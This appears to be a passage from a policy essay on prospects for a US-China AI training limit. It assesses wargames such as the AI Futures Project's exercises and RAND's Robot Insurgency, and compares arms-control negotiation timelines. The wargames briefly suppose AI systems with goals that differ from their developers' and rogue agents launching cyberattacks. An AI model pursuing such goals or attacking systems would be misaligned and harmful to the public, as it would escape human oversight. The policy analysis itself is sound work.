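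The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. Players take roles such as the American president, China's leaders and the head of an AI company, and one player represents the AI systems, whose goals may differ from those of their developers. The exercises make the danger more vivid than a table of payoffs does. But they assume that AI will soon automate AI research, and anyone who doubts this has little reason to treat the players' choices as predictions.

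In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, described in 2025, participants play senior American officials after a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents. They must consider whether a hostile state, terrorists or the AI itself is responsible, and the right response depends heavily on the answer. If a rogue system is to blame, China may be a useful partner, but if officials wrongly blame China, the crisis could destroy any existing agreement. The exercise is good evidence for the value of the incident channel that Trump and Xi discussed. It is weaker evidence about a training limit, because participants are managing an emergency rather than negotiating a treaty.

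Designers' assumptions strongly affect all these results. A designer who sets the odds of a catastrophe in a game partly decides whether restraint will look worthwhile, as with the payoff tables for the race to superintelligence. Players also know that nobody will really die or lose an election. People who volunteer for an AI exercise are probably more worried about AI than most officials are.

Even a careful count of outcomes would be imprecise. If agreements held in about half of 43 games, the margin of error would be roughly 15 percentage points, and larger if the same people played several times. Game designers could learn more by running one scenario many times and randomly varying a single feature, such as how quickly players discover cheating. If faster detection made agreements last longer across many groups, that would be useful evidence even if the exact odds of catastrophe remained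 unknown.

### How long an agreement might take

Any forecast of a binding agreement has to include both the chance that it is signed and the chance that it is kept. Plan A's supporters give their deal only about an even chance of lasting until 2040. Even if the United States and China had a 40% chance of signing such a deal, the chance that it would be signed and survive in good condition until then would be only about 20%.

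The history of arms control gives a rough idea of how long the negotiations might last.

| Agreement | Formal talks began | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months |
| First limits on long-range missiles | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years |

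If the United States and China began formal talks on a training limit in January 2027 and took as long as the talks in the table, they would sign between the middle of 2029 and the start of 2033. The AI Futures Project expects fully automated software engineering by about 2030, so an agreement could easily come too late. The table includes only talks that succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how likely talks are to succeed.

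A frightening incident could speed up agreement on a limit, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the test ban. But by then diplomats had already been arguing about the ban's terms for four years. To act quickly after an AI disaster, governments would need to start working out the terms of a limit well beforehand.
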